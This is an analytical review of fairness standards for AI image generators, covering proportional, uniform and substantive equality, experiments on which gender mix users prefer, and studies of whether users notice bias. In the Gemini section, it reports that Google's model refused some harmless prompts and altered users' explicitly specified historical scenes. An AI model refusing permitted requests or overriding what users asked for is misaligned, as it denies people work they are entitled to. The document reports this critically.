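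*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tests models separately on questions that require accuracy and on subjective ones, and proves that factuality and fairness trade off. A simple version applies to the chief executives. If *g* is the percentage of women in the pictures, the distances from the real share and from equal shares always satisfy:

|g − 10| + |g − 50| ≥ 40

A model can't bring both distances to zero, so truthfulness conflicts with uniform equality. But someone who thinks fairness means proportional equality would see no conflict.

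### Arguments for and against each standard

The best argument for proportional equality is that pictures affect what people believe about the world. If a widely used tool shows each group's real share of a job, it is less likely to mislead people about who does that job. Outsiders can also check the result against public statistics, which limits a developer's power to impose its own ideals. Participants in Richter and colleagues' experiment generally preferred this standard.

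Developers still have to choose which statistic to match. Richter and colleagues' figure of 10% covers the largest companies, but Gupta and Brown use an American labour statistic in which 31% of chief executives are women. The ten pictures could therefore include one woman or three. Women are 48% of American scientists, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. A model that showed 48% women but put every scientist in a physics laboratory would match the figure for scientists but not the one for physicists.

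The strongest objection to matching real shares is that they include the results of past exclusion. If companies refused for decades to promote women, a picture of today's chief executives reflects that history and can make it look normal to the next generation. A defender of the standard could reply that showing balanced boardrooms would hide the problem. That reply works well for a news article about inequality, but less well for a careers brochure meant to show girls what they could become.

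Uniform equality needs no statistics and treats neither gender as the default. A user who asks for "a CEO" has given no reason to prefer a man. One objection is that equal shares misrepresent the world. They also don't always help the group that people expect. Women are 87% of American registered nurses, so equal shares would reduce them to 50% of the nurses pictured.

For race, each group's target share also depends on how many groups the developer lists. EquiSteer's five groups get 20% each, but the software Gupta and Brown used sorts faces into six groups, which would get 16.7% each. Even 20% could be too low for some prompts. *A Proxy-Based Method* used surnames and places as indirect clues to race, and found some of the largest errors where Black people made up more than 40% of the real population. A model that gave them 20% there would meet the uniform standard while showing less than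 half their real share.

Groups can also be equal in number and still be portrayed unequally. For example, five of the ten chief executives could be women, all taking notes while the men speak. *Operationalizing Fairness* warns more generally that a model can reach a 50/50 split and still serve a group badly.

Substantive equality requires an AI tool to offset imbalances in the pictures people see elsewhere. Suppose someone sees 100 pictures of chief executives from other sources, ten of them showing women, and another 100 from an AI tool. If the tool shows equal shares of men and women, women will make up only 30% of all the pictures. To bring the total to half, the tool would have to show 90 women. Richter and colleagues link this standard to two philosophers' defences of affirmative action. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that it compensates for exclusion, and Thomas Nagel argued that it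 can serve the common good without injustice.

The developer has to choose whom to favour, by how much and for how long, so a private company would be making a political decision for people who may not know about it. Supporters can reply that no default is neutral, but that doesn't help the company decide whether women, an ethnic minority or disabled people should get the extra places in a set of only ten pictures.

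Hacker and colleagues call for more diversity than current models often offer. This need not imply affirmative action, although Richter and colleagues suggest that it might. For example, women were much rarer among the generated judges that Xiang describes than among real ones, so proportional equality alone would require far more female judges.

Another option is to let users choose. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that lets users ask for equal shares, American or worldwide statistics, or a custom target. A language model looks up the statistics, gives its sources and a confidence score, and rewrites the prompt into versions such as "a doctor who is Asian". The system then divides the pictures among these versions in the target proportions, which removes most of the chance variation between sets. In tests with 36 prompts, skin tones in the pictures moved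 toward the target.

This makes the standard visible, but Nizam and Davis don't claim that it makes the result fair. The language model could still find the wrong statistic, and most users may never change the default. Hacker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which businesses that use a model choose how inclusive its output should be, above a legal minimum.

### How harmless outputs can discriminate in aggregate

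Some output is harmful on its own, such as a racist insult. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this from inadequate representation, which appears only across many outputs. A single picture of a white male heart surgeon may be reasonable. But if a system gives almost everyone a similar picture, surgeons who aren't white men rarely appear, even though no individual picture is wrong.

Hacker and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* test of Stable Diffusion XL. When asked for a person receiving social services, the model generated images of only non-white people, most of them with darker skin. In reality, 63% of Americans who received food stamps were white and 27% were Black. Any one of those images could show a real recipient, so the stereotype is clear only when someone compares the whole set with the statistics.

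Klenk is more optimistic about detecting such patterns, because generative AI makes choices about representation visible and lets many people test them. That is true for a researcher who runs the same prompt 500 times, but an ordinary user who asks for one surgeon can't see a pattern in a single result.

This kind of harm is also hard to address under European Union discrimination law, which usually requires a "particular disadvantage", such as losing a job or a loan, that is difficult to trace to a set of pictures. Hacker and colleagues want the law to recognise less tangible harms. Their precedent is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court ruling that racially separate schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good, because separation marked Black children as inferior. They don't claim that biased pictures are as harmful as segregation, and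 they accept that the law can't punish every slight misrepresentation.

Their argument depends on people being affected by seeing pictures repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with pictures of financial managers supports this for short-term effects, but didn't measure lasting ones. The argument also needs a baseline, because we can't tell from a count of surgeons whether a group is underrepresented without deciding how often it should appear. Hacker and colleagues accept both real-world and ideal shares as possible measures. They favour aiming for a more equitable society, but leave the exact target open.

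### When the user wants one picture

When a picture shows only one person, the standards can apply to the chance that the person is a woman. For a request for "a CEO", that chance would be 10% under proportional equality, 50% under uniform equality, and higher still under substantive equality.

Hacker and colleagues suggest this kind of randomisation, although they warn that it can go wrong when the context matters. Randomising gives the right shares across users, but no user can tell from one picture which standard the developer chose. A program that always showed the most typical chief executive would show every user a man, so the full set of pictures would contain no women even though each one seemed to fit the statistics.

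### Thieves and prisoners

A group does not always benefit from appearing more often. If most known thieves are men, proportional equality would show mostly men. Uniform equality would show equal numbers of men and women, which overstates women's part in theft and hardly benefits them. A rule that favours the rarer gender would show mostly women, although this would not counter any disadvantage.

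A developer who cares about disadvantage would therefore have to reverse the rule for negative categories and show some groups less often than their real share. This matters most for race and religion. Xiang reports that more than 80% of the pictures generated for "inmate" showed people with darker skin, and warns that constantly showing Black men as inmates or Muslim men as terrorists could promote biased political narratives. Matching real prison statistics would not be neutral, since they also reflect how police and courts treat different groups. For food stamps, though, real statistics would correct the stereotype. Developers therefore need to check what a statistic measures before using it as a target.

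### Talking animals and unstated countries

There are no population statistics for talking bears. A developer could match the sex ratio of real bears, roughly half of which are female, or that of bears in existing children's books, which would repeat those writers' preference for male animals. Nizam and Davis's system uses equal shares when it can't find reliable figures, as with "a happy person", and that seems a sensible default for stories too. Substantive equality would make most animals female to offset the male animals in older books.

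Uniform equality could mean two things for animal characters, because an animal can be "it" as well as "he" or "she". It could mean a third each of female, male and neutral animals, or equal numbers of males and females among the animals that have a gender. The models that Finkley and colleagues tested wrote so few female animals that they failed under both definitions.

Statistics on heart surgeons exist but vary by country. Hacker and colleagues point out that the right pictures may differ between the United States, India and Mozambique, because the facts differ and people may hold different ideals. Nizam and Davis default to worldwide figures where they can find them, but a hospital in Mozambique would probably find its own country's figures more useful.

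Equal shares avoid this problem for gender but not for race. If a system gave five racial groups 20% each, only one in five surgeons it showed in a Mozambican hospital would be Black. Substantive equality depends even more on the country, because a disadvantaged minority in one country may be a powerful majority in another.

### Historical scenes and Google's Gemini

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini added racial variety to pictures of historical scenes where it was inaccurate. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Hacker and colleagues also cite its racially diverse versions of the American Founding Fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini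 AI 'got it wrong'*.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier, using its image model Imagen 2, and had tuned it to avoid known problems such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Because Gemini had users worldwide, Google also wanted requests such as "football players" or "someone walking a dog" to produce a range of people. But requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced what the user asked for.

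Raghavan gives two reasons for the failure. The tuning did not account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people, and over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. This is the company's own account, and Raghavan doesn't explain how the tuning worked or what share of each group Google was aiming for.

Richter and colleagues describe the episode as affirmative action, but Google's explanation doesn't establish that. Wanting "a range of people" is compatible with any of the three standards, depending on the range. The clearer mistake was to vary gender or ethnicity when the prompt had already determined it. An image of "a German soldier in 1943" can still vary in face and pose, but the historical setting rules out most of the variety that would suit "a football player".

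Such pictures are inaccurate, and Richter and colleagues also call them morally repellent because they put Nazi uniforms on members of groups that the Nazis persecuted and killed.

Turning off variety for every historical prompt would create different errors, since "an Allied soldier in 1943" could be Indian or African American. A system needs information about who took part in the event. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) provides a benchmark for testing this, which records the racial or gender make-up of 756 groups of participants in real historical events. It also proposes using historical facts to guide how much diversity a system adds. A user who wants an image of a stage production with a Black actor as George Washington could still ask for that in the prompt.

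## Which standard users prefer

Researchers have argued for each of these standards, but they have rarely asked users of image models which one they prefer. Richter and colleagues asked them in an experiment with 719 Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. They conclude that users want proportional equality, based on the proportions users believe are real. The average answers support this conclusion well, but individual answers vary much more. Most participants wanted pictures of chief executives to show a smaller share of men than they believed there is in reality.

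### How the experiment worked

Each participant first answered 15 questions about proportions in the United States, such as "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six were about the share of women or men among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists. (The paper's word is "kindergartner", which Americans normally use for a child, but participants estimated that 79% of the group were women, so they evidently had teachers in mind.) The other nine questions, on topics such as depression, hid the study's purpose and made it harder for participants to base their later choice on an earlier answer.

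The researchers then randomly assigned participants to the six categories, about 120 to each. Participants saw 11 AI-generated images, each showing ten people, with zero to ten women, and indicated which mix they found appropriate. The number of women rose from image to image for half the participants and fell for the other half. Proportional equality here meant choosing the image that matched one's own belief about the actual mix, so someone who believed eight in ten chief executives are men would choose the image with eight men.

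Finally, participants rated how morally good or bad the category was and completed a questionnaire on sexist attitudes.

### Preferred shares follow believed shares

In every category, participants on average preferred a gender mix that differed significantly from an equal split and leaned the same way as the mix they believed existed. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, the preferred and believed mixes did not differ significantly. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, participants preferred a mix somewhat closer to equal than the one they believed existed. The gap was largest for chief executives. Participants believed 80% of them were men but preferred to see about 66%.

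This pattern was similar among women and men, and among participants with low and high levels of sexist attitudes. Women and men both wanted the share of male chief executives to be 14 points lower than they believed it was.

Richter and colleagues used three regressions to estimate how closely preferences follow beliefs. If everyone applied proportional equality exactly, people who believed a share was 10 percentage points higher would also prefer a share 10 points higher.

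| What the regression takes into account | Coefficient | Rise in preferred share per 10 points of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's gender and sexist attitudes | 0.70 | 7 points |
| Also whether the category is mostly male, and whether it is morally bad | 0.45 | 4.5 points |
| Also whether these traits of the category change the effects of belief and sexist attitudes | 0.50 | 5 points, for mostly female, morally good categories |

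The first coefficient is higher partly because it includes differences between the categories. For example, people believe that men make up a larger share of firefighters than of nurses, and they also want that share to be larger. The second coefficient comes closer to comparing people who judged similar categories. By that estimate, if one person believes that 70% of chief executives are men and another believes 90%, the shares they prefer will differ by only 9 points.

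Participants' gender and sexist attitudes had no significant effect in any of the regressions. In the first regression, the difference in attitudes between the more and less sexist halves of the sample corresponds to about half a percentage point. The regressions are less informative about differences between categories, because there were only six categories.

### What individual participants chose

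The average choice can match people's beliefs even if most individuals choose something else. For firefighters, 37% of participants wanted a larger male majority than they believed exists, while 28% wanted a smaller one, an equal split or a female majority. These answers largely cancelled out in the average. The table compares participants' choices with their own beliefs.

| Category | Average believed majority | Same share | Smaller majority | Equal shares | Majority reversed | Larger majority |
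|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 80% men | 18% | 43% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| Firefighters | 82% men | 32% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Nurses | 76% women | 26% | 29% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teachers | 79% women | 30% | 21% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Terrorists | 85% men | 24% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| Thieves | 73% men | 26% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

The rows leave out participants who believed that the category was evenly split or had the opposite majority, about 6% overall.

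Across all categories, 26% of participants chose exactly the share they believed to be real. Only 5% chose equal shares, which is strong evidence that few users want an exact 50/50 split when they believe the real group is unbalanced. Another 14% wanted only the typical gender, although they believed the group was mixed. Richter and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted a typical example of the category and cared less about showing its variety.

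Richter and colleagues count the remaining pattern, in which 12% of participants reversed the majority, as substantive equality. But 13% of those who judged terrorists chose a female majority, and it's hard to see what disadvantage that would counter. People reversed the majority about as often for terrorists and thieves as for nurses and firefighters, so some of them may have misread the task or chosen carelessly. Support for substantive equality could therefore be lower than 12%.

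### How much forgetting can explain

Richter and colleagues argue that 26% is a lower bound on support for proportional equality. Participants had answered 15 questions before they saw the pictures, and some may have tried to match their earlier answer but misremembered it. Answers came in steps of 10 percentage points, so a small error would count as a different preference. Participants who wanted equal shares could not make this error because they didn't need to remember an earlier answer.

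About half of all participants chose the same majority gender as in their own estimate, but a different share. Two-thirds of them differed from their estimate by exactly one step. Even if all those one step away were trying to match their estimate, they would add about 34 percentage points to the 26%, for a total of 60%. The other 40% includes the people who chose equal shares or reversed the majority, the 6% left out of the table, and about 17% who kept the same majority but differed from their estimate by at least two steps.

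The true figure is probably below 60%, because one-step differences can have other causes. For example, someone who believed that 80% of chief executives are men might choose 70% as a compromise between reality and equality, and someone who believed that 90% of firefighters are men might choose 100% to get a typical picture. Near matches are also likely by chance. Two shares picked at random from the five possible majorities (60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%) would be the same or one step apart 52% of the time.

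Forgetting is a particularly weak explanation of the results for chief executives. Random forgetting should produce errors in both directions, but 43% of participants chose a smaller male majority than they believed exists, and only 12% chose a larger one. For firefighters, more participants chose a larger male majority than they believed exists than chose a smaller one. Random forgetting would also leave the regression coefficient close to 1, since the errors would mostly cancel out. The coefficient could be lower if people estimated the real share separately for the question and the picture, and their estimates varied.

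### Whether the cause of an imbalance matters

Participants believed that men make up 80% of chief executives and 82% of firefighters, but 64% wanted fewer men among the chief executives and only 28% wanted fewer among the firefighters. Different beliefs about the real shares can't explain that gap. Perhaps people think unfair exclusion keeps women out of top jobs, but that physical demands or personal choice keep them out of firefighting, though the experiment did not test this.

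The study by Tong and colleagues of an imaginary cancer-detection system gives some support to the idea that causes matter. It concerns infra-marginality, where real differences between groups make a fairness measure differ between them even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. For example, a program that always answers "no cancer" would be right 95% of the time in a group where 5% of people have cancer, but only 80% of the time in a group where 20% do. Unequal accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a system discriminates, and forcing accuracy to be equal can make the system worse.

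Tong and colleagues showed each participant 28 versions of the scenario. These varied the accuracy of models trained separately on two races, and how much training data each race had. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible systems from 1 to 7. If the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, the choices were:

- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% for both races
- 88% for one race and 78% for the other

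Participants preferred the unequal system to the 83% compromise by a statistically significant margin. Its lead over the system with 88% for everyone was less certain, but any lead is surprising, since 88% for everyone would help one race without harming the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models' results as a reference point and judged the final system by how far it departed from them.

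The amount of training data also affected the ratings. When the race with the better results had three or 20 times as much data, participants showed no significant preference among the three systems. When that race had less data, they tended to rate the unequal system as significantly fairer. They seem to have accepted a gap more readily when a shortage of data couldn't explain it.

Tong and colleagues conclude that people often judge equal results unfair when they see the difference between groups as legitimate, but the average ratings show only that equal results seemed less fair. The sample was also unusual. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 109, mostly for inconsistent, hurried or nearly identical answers. Of the 85 who remained, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale.

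Patients also benefit directly from an accurate diagnosis, whereas people don't benefit as directly from their group's share of the pictures. In a better test for image models, researchers would repeat the experiment with pictures of chief executives and firefighters, but first tell some participants that discrimination caused the imbalance and others that personal choice did.

### Choosing a policy instead of a picture

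Equal shares were much more popular in an experiment that asked about general policies. For *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) had 525 Americans try what they believed was a prototype image generator, but the researchers controlled what it showed. One group saw only objects, such as books and birds. The other two groups also saw pictures of people in 12 occupations. One of them saw equal numbers of women and men, and the other saw only the gender less typical of each occupation, such as four female physicists. Participants then chose the policy they preferred for AI pictures of professions.

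| Policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate numbers of women and men, even if society is unequal | 44% |
| Equal numbers, whatever the real shares | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| More women than men, if this helps to reduce inequality | 4% |
| Larger gender differences than in reality | 1.3% |

Accuracy was the most popular choice here too, and few people wanted to favour women. But about a third chose equal numbers, compared with 5% in Richter and colleagues' experiment. The available options probably explain part of the difference. Someone who wanted chief executives to be two-thirds men could choose exactly that from the 11 images, but had to pick "accurate" or "equal" in the policy question. Participants who didn't care could say so only in the policy question. People may also support equality as a principle and still choose something else when they see ten faces.

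The pictures participants had just seen may also have affected their choice. Women who had seen only objects most often chose accuracy, while women who had seen equal or reversed occupations most often chose equality. Men mostly chose accuracy in every group. Some preferences may therefore depend on whether people have seen an alternative, but the evidence is limited because the pictures did not significantly change how acceptable participants found any of the policies when they rated each one separately.

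The two experiments also had different results for gender. In Sim and colleagues' experiment, women rated equal numbers as slightly more acceptable than men did, while men were slightly more accepting of accurate and exaggerated numbers. Richter and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men, but their participants had to judge one specific category.

### Perceived reality as a standard

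A model that follows official statistics can look wrong to users who want pictures to match what they believe. Participants believed the share of female chief executives was about twice the real figure, which is 11% in Fortune 500 companies (Lake, 2026). But their belief is much closer to some statistics than to others.

| Chief executives | Women |
|---|---|
| Global 500, the world's largest companies, according to Fortune (2026) | 6.8% |
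| Fortune 500, the largest American companies, according to Lake | 11% |
| What participants believed | 20% |
| American labour statistic used by Gupta and Brown | 31% |
| What participants preferred | about 34% |

Participants overestimated women's share if they were thinking of the largest companies, but underestimated it if they were thinking of everyone with the title. The share they preferred was much closer to equality than the share they believed to be true, but it was also close to the labour statistic. A developer who used the Fortune 500 figure would show one woman in every ten people, while these users wanted three or four on average.

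The result for nurses is clearer. Participants believed that 24% of nurses are men, but according to labour statistics, 13% of registered nurses are. They wanted about a third of the nurses in the pictures to be men. If a model matched the statistics, many users would therefore think its pictures were more stereotyped than reality.

A developer could respond by matching the beliefs or by matching the statistics. Matching the statistics seems better for users who want pictures to reflect reality, since they would presumably want to correct a mistaken estimate. But the experiment can't confirm this, because Richter and colleagues never told participants the real shares. In a follow-up, they could tell participants the shares and see whether they change their choice of picture. Participants who kept their original choice may have wanted that mix for some other reason.

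Matching beliefs could also create a circle. People get some of their ideas about who leads companies from films, news and AI pictures. If developers then set their models to match those ideas, the pictures would seem to confirm them. A simple version is:

next belief = *m* × share in AI pictures + (1 − *m*) × share seen elsewhere

Here *m* is the influence of AI pictures on what people believe. Suppose people believe that 20% of chief executives are women, 11% of the chief executives they see outside AI pictures are women, and AI pictures have half the influence on their belief (*m* = 0.5).

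| What the models show | Women in AI pictures | Next belief |
|---|---|---|
| The believed share | 20% | 15.5% |
| The believed share, after a generation setting squares the odds | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| The share participants preferred | 34% | 22.5% |

In the first case, the belief still moves towards 11%, but the circle makes it move more slowly than it would without AI pictures. The belief falls below 11% only in the second case, where the model also exaggerates the majority. In the third case, following users' preferences could move beliefs further from the Fortune 500 figure. The real share also changes over time. According to Lake, women ran 7.4% of Fortune 500 companies in 2020, so pictures based on old beliefs could also make change less visible.

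How strongly pictures affect beliefs is uncertain. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports that inclusive media content can make people less biased. In its survey on fashion magazine covers, people estimated what percentage of Americans associate words such as "fashionable" with each of four racial groups. These estimates are beliefs about other people's attitudes, which are related to but different from beliefs about who holds a job.

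Sim and colleagues found weaker effects. In their first experiment, stereotyped pictures of occupations did not strengthen people's automatic association of men with brilliance. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes weakened it. People who saw them had an average score of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for people who saw only objects. In the second experiment, the reduction was significant only when compared with people who had used no image generator, and in the third it disappeared. The researchers suggest that a few stereotyped pictures may add little to a bias that is already strong. They didn't ask participants to estimate the real share of women in any job, so the first step of the circle still needs a direct test.

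### Race, nationality and under-represented groups

Both experiments on preferred shares tested only gender and only people in the United States. Richter and colleagues call for tests of other traits, including ethnicity and disability. In their results, women, the under-represented group, did not want more female chief executives than men did. This may not hold for race, because an under-represented racial group is often a minority of the population as well as of the profession.

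Interviews offer some evidence about race and nationality. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people, nine of them Black and six Asian. Participants described what they expected from prompts such as "a photo of a French person" and then looked at the generated pictures. They also compared pictures made from ordinary prompts with pictures made from prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to avoid stereotypes.

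Many participants said they valued diversity but found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they expected. One Asian woman expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and a beard, but was disappointed that the pictures of "a beautiful person" included no men. An Asian man first said that pictures of light-skinned women matched his idea of a beautiful person, but he preferred a more varied set after seeing it. As with the women in Sim and colleagues' experiment, seeing an alternative seems to have changed what he wanted.

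These interviews show that people can expect a picture without approving of it. They are weaker evidence of which mix of races and genders people prefer, because the rewritten prompts changed much more than race or gender. For example, they moved the Bangladeshi person from a market to a modern city, and they often replaced one person with a group. Even with the rewritten prompts, pictures of a dietitian still showed only women.

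People can also be unhappy with how a model portrays their group, even if the group appears often enough. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) studied this with Stable Diffusion in *I don't see myself represented here at all*. They first asked 133 online workers to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how well they matched expectations. The picture that most often came near the top was 40th of the 50 in similarity to the rest of the set, so the model's most typical people were not the ones users most expected.

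The researchers then interviewed 14 users from 12 countries about pictures of their own nationality and gender. People from marginalised groups, including non-binary people and people of colour, reported most of the harm. They described stereotypes, dehumanising portrayals and pictures in which they could not recognise themselves. Only one or two people came from each country, so the interviews can't show what most Indians or Egyptians want. They do reveal a gap in the experiments on shares, which counted only women and men, so a participant who wanted some of the ten people to be non-binary had no picture to choose.

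## Whether users notice bias, and what it does to their trust

Experiments suggest that people often miss a bias unless it produces a visible mistake, and that noticing one does not always lower their trust. Even someone who wants pictures to show the real share of women in a job may not notice when a model gets that share wrong. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for an audit. They can also mislead because users may notice a clumsy correction more easily than the bias it was meant to remove.

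### Racial patterns in training pictures

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports the three experiments described earlier, in which most of the 769 participants noticed no bias in a system's training pictures. In each experiment, participants were asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. The first used the mostly white happy faces and mostly Black sad ones. The second left some racial groups out, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions.

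The third experiment used both these versions and their opposites. Participants saw happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, only white faces, only Black faces, or a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, so the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants for the third. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias but, according to Penn State, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Race predicts emotion just as well when the unhappy faces are white, so these participants may have been reacting to an unflattering portrayal of their own group rather than to the pattern itself.

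People who gave the wrong answer may not have seen the pattern, or may have seen it without realising that a model would learn from it. If every sad face in the examples is Black, a model can make fewer errors in training by treating dark skin as a sign of sadness, but that isn't obvious to someone who has never thought about how models learn. Sundar favours the first explanation. The question about equal treatment doesn't fully separate the two, and they call for different remedies, since pointing out the pattern would help only people who understood why it mattered.

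### Labels that reassure

Some researchers want developers to tell users what is in the training data, so that people can judge a system before relying on it. Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, tested this idea with 597 participants. Chen lists four things that the experiment varied:

- whether participants saw that the training data were racially diverse
- whether they saw that the labellers, the people who tag the training pictures, were racially diverse
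- whether the system's results were racially biased
- whether the system invited feedback

Either sign of diversity led people to expect fairer results, and people who expected fairer results tended to have greater trust. Chen and Sundar attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people associate diverse data with fair outcomes. This shortcut can badly mislead them. For example, a label that gave only the overall racial mix would make a collection of 500 happy white faces and 500 sad Black faces look ideal, because it is half Black and half white. The label would have to give the racial mix for each emotion to reveal the problem, and the later experiments suggest that many users would still miss it.

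An earlier experiment, *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023), tested whether training data that look credible preserve people's trust after they see a system make biased mistakes. The 430 participants, about 80% of them white, saw sample training pictures with either all the labels correct or half of them wrong. Some then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. The system was a mock-up, so the researchers controlled every result.

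The table shows participants' trust in the system's competence and reliability, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How credible the training data seemed | No results shown | All four faces correct | Only white faces correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| High | 5.62 | 5.75 | 3.66 |

After the system had misread the Black faces, whether people found its data credible made almost no difference to their trust in its competence. But those who found the data credible felt more warmly towards the system and were more willing to act on its advice. Data that seems credible can therefore keep people relying on a system after they have started to doubt its competence.

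The biased version was also less accurate, making two mistakes in four while the unbiased version made none. No version made mistakes equally often with both races, so trust may have fallen because of the errors themselves and not because they affected only Black people.

Participants were also cautious about calling the system racist. On average, they rated its racial bias 4.07 out of 7, barely above the midpoint, compared with 1.70 for the accurate version. That caution is reasonable with so few faces. If a system makes two mistakes at random among two white and two Black faces, both will fall on the Black faces one time in six.

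In the 2024 experiment, asking users for feedback gave them a stronger sense of control, which went with more willingness to rely on the system. However, Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* reports that asking for feedback did not significantly change that willingness when the system was biased. When the system was unbiased, the request lowered people's intention to use it again, mainly among white users, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful.

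### Who perceives bias in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had never used the system they looked at, whereas *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123 Americans about chatbots they already knew. About 60% used chatbots more than once a week. On average, respondents mildly agreed that chatbots' answers were fair (3.40 out of 5) and agreed more strongly that the answers were polite (3.88). They rated discriminatory answers as fairly unlikely (2.16 on a scale where 1 meant "very unlikely").

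A statistical method that groups people with similar answers produced three types of user:

- **Hesitant Skeptics** (37 people) gave the lowest ratings for trust and fairness and saw the most risk of discrimination and misinformation.
- **Cautious Trusters** (42 people) gave high ratings for trust and fairness but saw a moderate risk of harmful answers.
- **Confident Adopters** (44 people) gave high ratings for trust and fairness and saw little risk.

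Users in the middle group thought discriminatory answers more likely than the Confident Adopters did, but rated chatbots' decisions as about equally fair. People can evidently expect some bias and still call a system fair overall.

People who used chatbots more often tended to see them as fairer. About two-thirds of the Confident Adopters used chatbots more than once a week, while only 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics were frequent users. Experience may reassure people, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid them. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show which explanation is right, but it gives no sign that regular users become better at spotting bias.

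The ratings also measure something broader than fairness between groups. The eight statements behind the main fairness score include one about whether answers are neutral and unbiased, but others are about whether they are accurate, honest and thorough. The score correlated more strongly with fear of misinformation (−0.67) than with fear of discrimination (−0.58). Someone who finds a chatbot accurate may therefore rate it as fair without considering how it portrays women or Black people.

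Belonging to a minority had no consistent effect. Participants who weren't heterosexual had about five times the odds of being Hesitant Skeptics. Non-white participants seemed more likely to be Confident Adopters, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

National polls cover many more people but ask less specific questions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* drew on a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Only 18% thought that AI design takes Black adults' views into account, and 17% thought so for Hispanic adults, according to TheHub.news' *AI Doesn't Speak for Everyone*. Among AI experts, the figures were 27% and 25%. These figures measure opinions about whose views influence AI design, not how many people have seen a chatbot treat a group unfairly.

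*Americans and AI 2026*, a newer Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That looks harsher than the mild approval in Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey, but about half of Pew's respondents never used chatbots, and people can distrust an industry without disliking one of its products.

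General pessimism about AI also does not reliably predict who will notice racial bias. White adults were more likely than Black adults to expect AI to harm society (43% versus 35%), but Black participants were more alert to bias in the experiment with training pictures.

### What one user can see

Even people who use a model every day may never see the evidence an audit relies on. In the engineer example, women are 25% of the training images but 10% of the output. Four images in a row would all show men 66% of the time with this biased model, but also 32% of the time with a model whose output matched its training data.

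A user would need about 40 pictures to tell the two models apart with reasonable confidence. A user who suspected bias when five or fewer of the 40 showed women would catch the biased model 79% of the time and wrongly suspect the accurate one 4% of the time. Few users would make that many pictures, count the women and know to compare the result with 25%.

Expectations make the pattern even harder to notice. Richter and colleagues found that people tend to want pictures that resemble the gender mix they believe exists. A series of male engineers may therefore look normal to anyone who believes most engineers are men. Users who already believe that many engineers are women would be the most likely to object.

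Individuals also can't see some biases because they have no other result to compare with their own. Unlike the researchers in the mortgage experiment, a real applicant receives only one decision and can't see what would have happened at another address. Similarly, a woman whose chatbot-written résumé gives her less experience than it would have given a man won't see anything wrong unless she compares the two versions.

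### When every picture shows a man

In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users do see a strong pattern. In August 2024, 437 American adults first read either an essay about gender bias in generative AI or a general essay about the technology. They then chose two of six occupations, such as surgeon, engineer and lawyer, and used a mock image generator to produce four pictures of each. Half of the participants got eight men, and the rest got four men and four women.

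On average, the all-male pictures did not significantly affect trust, with a difference of 0.08 points on a five-point scale. Reading about bias first did not change this average effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may not reflect much while trying a new tool, or that a short session is not enough to change their minds. Trust was also low to begin with, averaging 2.08, so it had limited room to fall.

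The researchers found an effect on trust only when they accounted for how much participants thought the people around them approved of generative AI. The table shows how the all-male pictures changed trust compared with the balanced ones.

| Approval of AI among people around the participant | After the general essay | After the essay about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1 out of 5) | +0.36 | −0.49 |
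| Middle (3 out of 5) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Highest (5 out of 5) | −0.45 | +0.33 |

Only the −0.45 is statistically significant on its own. It means that people in the most approving circles lost trust when they saw the biased pictures without first reading the essay about bias. If they had read it, the pictures did not significantly change their trust. In the least approving circles, the essay made the effect of the pictures more negative. This is a three-way interaction, because how the essay changed the effect of the pictures depended on the participant's social circle.

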